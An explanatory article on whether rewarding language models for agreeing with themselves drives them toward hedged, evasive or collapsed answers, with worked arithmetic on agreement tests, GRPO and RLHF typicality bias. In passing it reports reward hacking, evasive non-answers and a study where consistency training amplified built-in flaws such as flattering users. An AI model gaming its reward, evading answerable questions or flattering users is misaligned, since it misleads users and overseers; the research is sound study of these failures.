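# Does Rewarding Self-Consistency Make Language Models Hedge and Evade?

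## What it means to reward a model for agreeing with itself

A language model can give several different answers to the same question. Developers use the pattern of those answers as a clue to which is correct, because an answer that a model gives nine times out of ten is more likely to be right than one it gives once. They can also make agreement a goal, either by picking the answer that a model repeats most or by training the model to repeat itself more. This is attractive because it avoids the cost of supplying correct answers. An *agreement reward* is any score that rises when a model's answer matches its own other answers.

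Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself might make it drift towards vague or evasive answers, which are easier to repeat but of little use to the person who asked. "The early 1930s" is easier to repeat than "March 1932", and "it is hard to say" is easier still.

### Where the different answers come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. One early pick can change the whole answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. The answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

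A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model asked when a bridge opened gives "1932" a probability of 0.6, "1931" 0.3 and "1934" 0.1. At temperature 0.5, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and close to zero the model answers "1932" every time. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a model agree with itself more often without improving the model. The most probable answer, here "1932", is called the *mode answer*, and it can be specific or vague, right or wrong.

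Training changes the probabilities of a model's answers. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of example answers, which makes similar answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives its scores indirectly from people's judgments. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), OpenAI developed InstructGPT by fine-tuning a model, training a second model on people's preferences between answers, and then using the second model's scores as the reward.

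Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is one way of making the update. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the push on answer $i$ depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If five of eight answers are "1932" and three are "1931", and the reward is 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise, each "1932" gets a push of about +0.77 and each "1931" about −1.29. If all eight answers match, every reward equals the mean and the push is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a group with nearly equal rewards contributes almost nothing to training, however many of its answers are wrong.

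A KL penalty subtracts from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Lambert justifies the penalty in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* on the grounds that a model that learns too much from one reward gets worse outside the material it trained on. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two recent model families, left the penalty out.

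### Three ways to reward agreement

The oldest method leaves the model unchanged. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 worked answers to each question and returned the most common final answer. They called this self-consistency, a name later authors have used for almost any kind of coherence. The majority vote estimates the mode of the model's answers.

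Other developers train the model on the result of the vote. The model samples several answers, and the training procedure treats the most frequent one, called a *pseudo-label*, as correct without anyone checking whether it is true. An update then makes that answer more probable.

Developers can also vary the prompt and train the model to give the same answer to each version. The variation may be a rewording ("When did the bridge open?" versus "What year did the bridge first carry traffic?") or a cue that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a user adding "I'm fairly sure it was 1931".

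Majority voting can return a vague answer only if the model already gives that answer more often than any other, but training can turn a rare vague answer into the usual one. This can happen if the vague answer appears in the samples and scores well on the *agreement test*, the rule that decides whether two answers count as the same. If most of the sampled answers are "1932" and one is "early 1930s", an exact-match test would penalize the vague answer, while a test that checks only for contradictions would accept it.

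### Five replies about one bridge

Suppose someone asks a model an ordinary question about a bridge that opened in 1932, then asks twenty more times for only the year. The twenty samples show what the model can answer. The numbers below are invented.

| Reply to the ordinary question | Twenty samples of the year | What the reply is |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1932." | 19 give 1932 | Calibrated specific answer |
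| "Probably 1932, possibly 1931." | 12 give 1932, 8 give 1931 | Justified hedge |
| "Opening dates can be hard to establish. An official source would be best." | 19 give 1932 | Evasion |
| "It opened once construction was complete." | 19 give 1932 | Generic answer |
| "It opened in 1934." | 17 give 1934 | Confidently wrong mode answer |

Wording alone does not show whether a hedge is justified. "Probably 1932, possibly 1931" is a good answer from a model whose samples split twelve to eight between those years, but a poor one from a model that gives 1932 nineteen times in twenty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measured this in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They drew twenty further answers to a question, took the share that did not contradict the original answer as the model's confidence, and compared it with how decisive the original answer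 sounded. On their account, a hedge is justified when the two match. In the twelve-to-eight case, "1932" gets a confidence of 0.6, while "the early 1930s" gets 1.0 because it contradicts none of the samples, which suggests why vagueness and agreement go together.

Their measure does not test whether an answer is correct. A model that gives 1934 in seventeen of twenty samples, and states 1934 flatly, does well even if the bridge opened in another year. We need to know when the bridge opened to distinguish the first row of the table from the last. Measuring calibration in the full sense, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, likewise requires correct answers to many questions.

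Motive does not help identify evasive answers either. Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague or noncommittal answers given to avoid controversy or placate people. But an agreement reward could produce the same kind of answer about a bridge, where there is no controversy to avoid and nobody to placate.

### Blandness, evasion and collapse need different evidence

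People who worry about agreement rewards tend to conflate three outcomes. A model may become bland, giving hedged or generic answers in place of specific ones. It may become evasive and stop answering questions that it could have answered. Or it may collapse, losing variety until it gives one answer regardless of correctness or even of the question. A collapsed model can still give specific answers; for example, it might answer "1932" whenever it is asked when a bridge was built.

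The evidence for blandness is a drop in *specificity*, meaning how many possibilities an answer rules out, on questions where the model has a specific answer to give. Counting hedging words is a poor substitute, because "probably 1932" contains a hedge but still answers the question, while "it opened once construction was complete" has no hedge and gives no date. *Jagged Judges* (2026) scores hedging and refusal on separate five-point scales, which is a sensible start.

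Evasion is harder to identify, since one must show that the model could have answered. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, ran into this problem when they asked five models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the key name removed ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete versions, which is often the right thing to do. The two raters agreed closely with each other, yet they had marked many such replies as wrong answers, and the researchers later moved 247 replies to a separate category for abstentions. Hedging was also a poor guide to error in these data, since 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

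A refusal rate counts overt evasion, which is open refusal, but misses covert evasion, which looks like an answer and sidesteps the point. *EvasionBench* (2026), a benchmark built on company executives' replies to analysts, borrows this distinction from research on politicians.

Collapse appears in the training curves and in the spread of answers across different questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a run in which accuracy dropped sharply late in training while the reward kept rising, and the model's written reasoning became formulaic. The reward was an evaluator's verdict rather than agreement, but the same gap between rising reward and falling accuracy is the sign to look for when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself.

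### The worry in its strongest published form

The clearest statement of the worry comes from advocates of agreement rewards. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that many familiar failures of language models, such as giving way to a user's stated opinion, are failures to behave coherently across related prompts. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time and so cannot see them. Their remedy is a consistency function $\phi$ that scores a whole set of related prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ together with the model's answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$. In the simplest version $\phi$ is 0 when the answers stand in the required relation and −1 when they do not. Training then adds the expected value of $\phi$ to an ordinary objective:

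$$\max_{\theta}\ \Big[\, \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})\big] \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\mathcal{L}$ is an objective that looks at single answers, such as imitating correct examples or staying close to a reference model. $\lambda$ sets how strongly agreement counts. Pres and colleagues deliberately leave the required relation open. For example, answers to reworded questions should be equivalent, while learning a new fact should change the answers to every question it bears on accordingly. Reinforcement learning can use $\phi$ directly as the reward, and fine-tuning can sample answers, keep the consistent ones and train on those.

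Now remove $\mathcal{L}$ and put the bridge question through what remains, with "no factual inconsistency" as the required relation. Two replies of "1932" score 0, the maximum. Two replies of "1934" also score 0, and so do two replies of "it is hard to say". Nothing in $\phi$ ranks them. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and such a model would agree with itself perfectly too. (Ordinary accuracy tests push the other way, as they also point out, because "I don't know" earns no points and a guess sometimes does.)

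Pres and colleagues warn that "degenerate fixed points", states that further training leaves unchanged, may satisfy a consistency metric while the answers are unhelpful. They give the example of a model that becomes overly conservative and so trivially avoids contradiction. Under GRPO, this behaviour could last because once every answer in a group agrees, the agreement reward no longer changes the model, so it would not restore the specific answer.

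They propose two safeguards. One is to train for agreement jointly with ordinary fine-tuning or RLHF objectives that reward helpfulness and specificity. The other is to add agreement training at the end, with a penalty on drifting from the earlier model. A reward for specificity favors "1932" over "it is hard to say". A penalty on drift only keeps the model close to its earlier behavior, so if the model already hedged a good deal, the penalty will preserve that.

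The warning takes up only a couple of sentences, and the paper reports no experiment in which a model ended up in such a state. It shows only that $\phi$ permits one. Whether training leads there is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on what else is in the objective and which answers the model was giving to begin with.

### The opposite expectation

Wang and colleagues assumed the reverse. They conjectured that correct reasoning, even when it takes different routes, agrees on its final answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. If so, rewarding agreement should favour answers that are specific and right. The correct answer can win the vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time, but whose correct answer still wins because its errors scatter. In the bridge example, six samples out of twenty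 might give 1932 while the other fourteen are spread over ten different years. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) found that more frequent answers were more often correct.

The assumption fails when many of the wrong answers are the same. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested 198 graduate-level science questions and found that majority voting hurt on 56.6% of them for one small model and 65.7% for another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared identical model weights with a reasoning mode on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. Reasoning raised that rate in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems. It also made the model wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled in the overall accuracy of the vote.

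In these failures, however, the answers were numbers or option letters, and the models were confidently wrong. None had become vague, so although the failures count against Wang's assumption, they are not yet evidence that rewarding self-consistency makes models hedge.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately built flaws into models and then trained those models for consistency. The training suppressed some brittle flaws, such as exploiting loopholes in a reward, and amplified more coherent ones, especially flattery of the user's opinions. Whether it suppressed or amplified a flaw depended on which behaviours stayed stable when the procedure varied its inputs. The flaws were artificial, so the result may not generalise. If it does, the effect on a given model's hedging would depend on whether its vague replies are more stable than its specific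 ones.

One way to test whether an agreement reward causes hedging is to train a model with the reward, train a second copy the same way without it, and compare their answers to questions that the untrained model answers correctly nearly every time. If the first model now answers "the early 1930s" where it used to answer "1932", and the second still answers "1932", that is good evidence that the reward causes hedging. More hedging on questions where the untrained model's answers varied would be much weaker evidence, since a calibrated model should hedge there. If Wang's assumption is right, accuracy should rise along with agreement, replies should stay as specific as before, and the gains should come on questions where the correct answer was already the most common. If agreement rises while accuracy falls on questions where a wrong answer was the most common, the training has reinforced that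 wrong answer, which a test that looks only for hedging would miss.

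## Deciding when two answers count as the same

Whether vague answers earn a higher agreement reward depends largely on how agreement is tested and on which answers the model gives most often when training starts.

### How often two samples match

Suppose the test sorts answers into groups, so that two answers match exactly when they fall in the same group, and suppose the model's answer falls in group $i$ with probability $p_i$. Draw two samples independently. Both land in group $i$ with probability $p_i \times p_i$, and adding up over the groups gives the chance of a match:

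$$P(\text{match}) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

No $p_i$ exceeds 1, so $p_i^2 \le p_i$ and the sum cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only when a single group has all the probability. The formula does not depend on what the answers mean, so a model that always gives the same answer reaches the maximum, whether that answer is specific or vague, right or wrong. Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026) observed part of this in *Ask, Solve, Generate*, with a model that answers questions about images. The spread of its answers was close to zero both when it was consistently right and when it was consistently wrong.

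In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) train on almost exactly this quantity. They sample $G$ answers to a question, group them by meaning, and reward each answer with the share of the sample that falls in its group. The average reward is $\frac{1}{G} + \left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)\sum_i p_i^2$, with the first term included because every answer matches itself. They acknowledge that such an objective permits "trivial solutions", such as a model settling on confident wrong answers. To guard against this, they train only on questions where the answers are neither very uniform nor very scattered. This excludes questions on which the model has already settled, but it cannot distinguish a fairly common hedge from a fairly common correct answer.

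If the maximum is indifferent, the starting probabilities have to break the tie. In a simplified picture of training, each update multiplies the probability of answer $i$ by $e^{\eta r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its reward and $\eta$ the size of the step, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. When the reward is the answer's own probability, the ratio between two answers changes like this:

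$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \frac{p_i}{p_j}\, e^{\eta (p_i - p_j)}$$

The more common answer gains on the less common one at every step, and gains faster as its lead grows. A vague answer therefore comes to dominate if it starts as the most common, and fades away if it starts at 1%. Real training is noisier, because the second most common answer will often outnumber the first in a group of eight samples, and an update on one question also shifts the model's answers to others.

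### Vaguer answers match more often

Now merge two groups, $i$ and $j$, into one. Together they used to contribute $p_i^2 + p_j^2$ to the chance of a match. The merged group contributes

$$(p_i + p_j)^2 = p_i^2 + p_j^2 + 2p_i p_j$$

The extra term is never negative, so merging never lowers agreement, and it raises agreement whenever both answers had nonzero probability. Any coarser grouping is a series of such merges, so the same holds for grouping years into decades or decades into centuries.

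A model might answer a question about a date with 1867, 1868, 1869 and 1871, at probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With exact matching, two samples agree with probability 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If answers in the same decade count as the same, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and agreement rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If answers in the same century count as the same, agreement is 1.

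Whether the reward encourages vague answers depends on whether the scoring program or the model merges years in the same decade. If the program counts any two years in the same decade as a match, the model already scores 0.82 when it writes "1867", so it gains nothing by writing "the 1860s" instead. The reward also doesn't help the model choose between 1867 and 1868. If the program requires an exact match, the model can raise its agreement, and so its reward, from 0.30 to 0.82 by writing the decade wherever it would have written a year.

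The inequality compares two finished models, however, and training has to get from one to the other. Suppose the model above wrote "the 1860s" once in a hundred samples. Under exact matching, that reply would score about 0.01 and "1867" about 0.4, so training would suppress the vague reply long before it became common enough to score higher. Under an exact-match or same-meaning test, a hedge must already be common when training starts for training to favor it.

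### A hedge against three specific answers

The hedge's head start can be small when several specific answers split the remaining probability. Suppose a model replies "the late 1860s" with probability 0.30, and 1867, 1868 and 1869 with probabilities 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20. It names a specific year 70% of the time, but the hedge is still its most common reply. The table gives each reply's expected score if replies are scored by their chance of matching another random sample.

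| Reply | Same meaning | No contradiction | Only four-digit years accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The late 1860s" | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1867 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 1868 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 1869 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Under a same-meaning test, each reply matches only copies of itself, so its score equals its probability and the hedge scores highest by a narrow margin. In the simplified picture, with $\eta = 1$, one update raises the ratio of the hedge's probability to that of 1867 from 1.07 to 1.09. A little sampling noise could easily reverse that increase.

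If two answers instead count as the same whenever they don't contradict each other, "the late 1860s" matches every reply and scores 1.00, while 1867 matches only itself and the hedge and scores 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58. The same update now raises the ratio to 1.63. The hedge also no longer needs to start out more probable than 1867. Even at a probability of 0.01, it would score 1.00 as long as it appeared among the samples, because its score doesn't depend on how often the model gives it.

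This happens because "does not contradict" doesn't sort answers into groups. The hedge is compatible with both 1867 and 1868, but the two years are incompatible with each other, so the sum of squares no longer applies. A model that always gives the same answer still reaches the maximum reward of 1, whether that answer is "1867" or the hedge. The test changes how steeply the reward rises as the model approaches that maximum.

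Hedging gains the most reward over a precise answer when the model is unsure. If its samples give 1932 nineteen times in twenty, "1932" scores at least 0.95 and the hedge gains at most 0.05 on it. This is somewhat reassuring, because a hedge may be justified when the model is uncertain. But GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards within a group, which can magnify small gaps. Suppose eight samples contain six replies of "1932", one "1931" and one "the early 1930s". If each reply counts as matching itself and the hedge matches every reply, they score 0.875, 0.25 and 1. After normalisation, each "1932" has an advantage of +0.29, the "1931" has −2.60, and the hedge has +0.87, three times as much as any single "1932". The six correct replies still have a larger total advantage than the one hedge, so it isn't obvious which answer training would favour in practice.

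The last column of the table shows that a developer can easily remove the problem. A program that accepts only a four-digit year gives the hedge no reward, and 1867 scores highest. This works for questions whose answers have a known format. But it would also give no reward to a justified hedge, so the model learns to name a year whether or not it has good grounds for one.

### Tests that keep vague answers apart

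Thawkar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if they matched exactly after cleanup. Before counting votes, their program puts each answer in lower case, strips punctuation and extra spaces, and cuts the text to a short core. They also took separate steps to keep the answers specific. The prompt limits the model to five words and forbids "vague count words or uncertainty phrases", and the reward penalizes answers with little information. In one run the median answer was one word. Their results therefore don't show how rewarding agreement alone would have affected the model's hedging, though the precautions suggest that the designers expected problems.

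Exact matching fails when the same answer is worded in different ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. They used high entropy over the groups (many meanings, none dominant) as a warning sign that the model was making things up.

Two-way entailment counts two answers as different when one is more detailed than the other. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and one sample gave 1998 while two gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but the year does not entail the full date, so the test counted the samples as disagreeing. They present this as a flaw, which is reasonable, because the difference probably wouldn't matter to the person asking. In a reward, though, this strictness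 is useful, because the bare year scores one third and the full date two thirds. A test that required entailment in only one direction could have given the year full marks, because all three samples entail it.

The accuracy of a same-meaning test also depends on the model that applies it. Zhang and colleagues first grouped free-text answers with DeBERTa, a language model with 300 million parameters, and reported poor grouping and "frequent reward hacking", meaning that the trained model found ways to score well without answering well. Switching to a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters fixed this. The paper gives no examples of the hacked answers, so readers can't tell whether they were vague.

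Even with a better verifier, the groups their procedure forms could depend on the order of the samples. The procedure compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and adds it to the first group where the verifier finds a match. Suppose the verifier were lenient enough to treat "1867" as equivalent to "the late 1860s". If that hedge came first, all three years would join its group, but if it came after "1867", it would join only that year's group.

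*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) drops entailment and instead turns each answer, together with its question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups answers whose numbers are close together. The question is included because "London" alone could mean many things. But two sentences that differ only in "1867" and "1868" may also be very close. A loose threshold would merge them and make the test coarser, while a tight one might separate two wordings of the same year.

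### Tests that let vague answers in

Researchers don't always distinguish between the tests in the table. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines consistency as the share of output pairs whose distance falls below a threshold, and describes a consistent pair as "non-contradictory or semantically equivalent". The hedge in the example above scores 1.00 if pairs only have to be non-contradictory, but 0.30 if they have to be semantically equivalent.

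Coarse labels can also make a model look consistent when its answers differ. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) scores a model's consistency across rewordings after mapping each reply to a label, which may be a number or one of "correct", "incorrect" and "abstain". With the three-way labels, all wrong answers match one another and so do all refusals. If 1867 is the correct year, the model that spread its answers over four years has an agreement of $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$, up from 0.30, because three different errors now count as the same answer. This does little harm in an evaluation that also reports accuracy. If this agreement were the only term in a reward, a model that refused every time would receive the full reward.

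Graded measures of distance can favour answers in the middle of the scale. *Think Again!* (2025) measures how stable a model's opinions are when the same question comes up repeatedly. It places strong opinions at −1 and 1, weak ones at −0.5 and 0.5, and neutrality at 0. It places refusals at $0.5i$, on the imaginary axis, because refusing is a different act from being neutral. That is sensible for measurement, but if someone rewarded a model for keeping these distances small, a refusal would score better than a strong opinion, and a neutral reply would score better than both. Against an even mix of the four opinions, the average distance is 1.00 for a strong opinion, 0.91 for a refusal and 0.75 for a neutral reply.

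Partial credit for overlapping text has a similar effect. When Thawkar and colleagues check a generated image, they compare the model's answers about it with expected answers. An exact match scores 1.0, and an answer that contains the other or is contained in it scores 0.8. They do not use this rule for the agreement vote. If they did, "1998" would score 0.8 against every full date in 1998, including dates that contradict each other.

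Compatibility with every sample is a reasonable goal if something else requires detail. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born and got 22 March, 19 May and 15 August, all in 1958. A majority vote can't settle on a date because each appears only once. Their method returns the most informative answer consistent with all the samples, "1958", which is correct.

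Without the words "most informative", the method could also return "the twentieth century". The extreme case is what Yona and colleagues call a trivial answer, one that someone could produce from the question with the name blanked out. "Earth" is a trivial answer to "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", and no sample that names a town will contradict it.

### Agreement across rewordings

When the two answers come from different prompts, the chance of a match becomes $\sum_i p_i q_i$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of answer $i$ under the first and second prompts. Suppose a model asked "When did the bridge open?" answers 1932 with probability 0.9 and 1931 with probability 0.1. Asked "What year did the bridge first carry traffic?", it answers 1932 with probability 0.6 and 1931 with probability 0.4. The answers match with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

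The model can raise that figure with a specific answer only if it recognises that both prompts have the same date as their answer. It must do this again for every other pair in the training set, with a different answer each time. It can answer "It depends" to both prompts about the bridge, and to any other prompt, without recognising that they match, so an update that makes this answer more likely after one question may well make it more likely after the next. This argument only concerns which solution is easier to learn, and a training experiment would be needed to show that models actually learn the easier one.

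Rewordings that change a question's meaning strengthen the incentive to answer vaguely. The year a bridge officially opened may differ from the year it first carried traffic, so a model asked about each should give different answers. The agreement reward would penalise those correct answers, but not a vague reply given to both questions. Developers who generate rewordings automatically therefore need to check that they preserve the question's meaning, as *Same Question, Different Answers* does by using validated versions.

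Thawkar and colleagues avoid the difficulty by changing only the instructions around a question and repeating the question word for word. Their model has much less to recognise, so a vague reply should have less of an extra advantage.

Another remedy is to include questions that require different answers, which the consistency function of Pres and colleagues allows. A model that gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened should answer "no" to "Had the bridge opened by 1931?" and "yes" to "Had the bridge opened by 1933?" A model that answers "it depends" to both fails the test.

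### Contrast-consistent search

In contrast-consistent search, the pull towards a noncommittal answer and its repair can both be written down exactly. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method to find out what a model represents as true without using any correct answers. The method leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that maps the model's internal activations to a probability. It therefore offers a mathematical parallel to an agreement reward, but no direct evidence about how trained models write.

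The method starts from a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two statements from it, one answering yes ($x^+$) and one answering no ($x^-$). The language model processes both. The method subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and does likewise for "no", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true. Those two probabilities should add up to 1, which suggests a penalty for failing to do so:

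$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\big]^2$$

A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies this perfectly. Burns and colleagues noticed the problem and added a second penalty, which is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
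|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The confidence term turns the evenly split answer from one of the best consistent answers into the worst. It can't be used alone, because a probe that calls every statement false would then have no loss, as the last row shows. The term also penalises justified doubt as well as evasion. If the evidence really is 70 to 30, the honest answer has a loss of 0.09 and false certainty has none.

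The method worked fairly well. Averaged over five models, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. But the table also shows that (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same loss, so the loss does not determine which side is "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

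The same gap can appear when a model states its probabilities in words. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) asked models for the probability of a claim and of its complement. When the models were given evidence, the two probabilities added up to exactly one for 215 of 288 pairs from a Qwen model and 210 of 288 from a Llama model. A model that always answered "50%" would have scored 288, so the paper treats this as a measure of consistency and does not use it to rank the models by factual accuracy.

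The later *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has to avoid a different trivial solution. It searches for a set of labels that the model can predict well from one another. Giving every item the same label would achieve that, so the method adds logical constraints to rule it out. For instance, a rule that two contradictory claims cannot both be true prevents the method from marking every claim true. Here a consistency requirement prevents the trivial solution because it requires certain labels to differ.

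Excluding the evenly split answer still does not ensure that a probe finds the truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve the best possible loss by tracking any yes-no feature of the questions. Let $h(q)$ be 1 for an arbitrary set of questions, such as those with an even number of letters, and 0 for the rest. Set $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both losses are 0.

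Their experiments showed that this can happen in practice. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then trained probes to classify the reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting values, had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt reported the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

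The same probes did classify the reviews well on ordinary prompts, so the method can find the right feature when it is prominent enough. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise warns that the most prominent feature left after normalisation may not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues also found that standard techniques without a consistency loss made similar predictions, which suggests that the loss contributed little to the original results.

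## What preference training has already done to the starting model

An agreement reward mostly strengthens answers that are already common, so its effect depends on how the model answered beforehand. If a model hedges on 40% of political questions after agreement training but hedged on 38% before, the reward has changed very little. Likewise, a model that states wrong dates without hedging may have done so before the training. Most starting models have already gone through fine-tuning and some training on human preferences, and both can change how varied, vague and confident their answers are.

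### Early evidence that answers narrow

Researchers noticed a loss of variety in models' output soon after RLHF came into wide use. They usually call it mode collapse, although the models rarely lose all their variety. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early work. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise text and found that reinforcement learning made the summaries less varied in wording and meaning. That year, Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote with an RLHF-trained model produced more similar essays than people who used a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Other researchers reported that the first release of ChatGPT could not produce a varied set of jokes.

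The narrowing seems to be gradual. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of a model's responses, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability across possible responses, fell continuously during training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) states that base models often assign well-calibrated probabilities to their answers and that RLHF models may lose this calibration.

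None of this shows that the answers became vague. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained a model to recommend a city for a trip. When they rewarded quality alone, the model tended to recommend the same city repeatedly. That is a severe loss of variety, but each answer still named a specific city.

### Why raters may favour the familiar

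Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the narrowing to the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and to think it more truthful. If raters do this too, then of two equally good answers they will prefer the more typical one. The paper calls this typicality bias and writes the reward as

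$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good answer $y$ to prompt $x$ really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives that answer, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' bias, and is zero if they have none.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 and 0.65 ± 0.07 with probabilities from GLM 4.5.

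The next step is to see what such a reward does in training. If $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, the best possible model under the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Putting in the biased reward turns the $\alpha$ term into an extra power of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

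If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 is equivalent to lowering the temperature. With $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5.

This can produce overconfidence about facts as well as repetitive jokes. Raters who don't know whether a bridge opened in 1931 or 1932 will rate the two dates equally. An exponent of 2 then raises the probability of "1932" from 0.6 to 0.78, just as a temperature of 0.5 did in the earlier bridge example. If the base model's most likely answers to questions like this were right 60% of the time, they are still right only 60% of the time. A developer who later sampled this model would find that its answers often agreed, even though it had never been rewarded for agreement.

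The evidence supports the direction of the bias better than its size, for two reasons. First, correctness is only part of what makes an answer good, so a clearly written answer might be both more probable and more helpful, in which case some of $\alpha$ is a preference for quality. Second, the researchers fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't go directly into the exponent.

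*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a more accurate reward model would not help, because it would reproduce the raters' bias faithfully. But the narrowing is not inevitable, according to the paper. Depending on the model and the dataset, answers can also be more varied than the ones they should match.

Typicality bias favours the base model's most probable reply, which can be specific. *Verbalized Sampling* opens with an example in which a model is asked five times for a joke about coffee and tells the same one each time, about a coffee that got mugged. If the most probable reply is a hedge, the bias makes the hedge more probable. The model in the earlier example replies "the late 1860s" with probability 0.30 and "1867" with probability 0.28. If raters thought all its replies equally good, an exponent of 2 would raise these probabilities to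 0.35 and 0.31.

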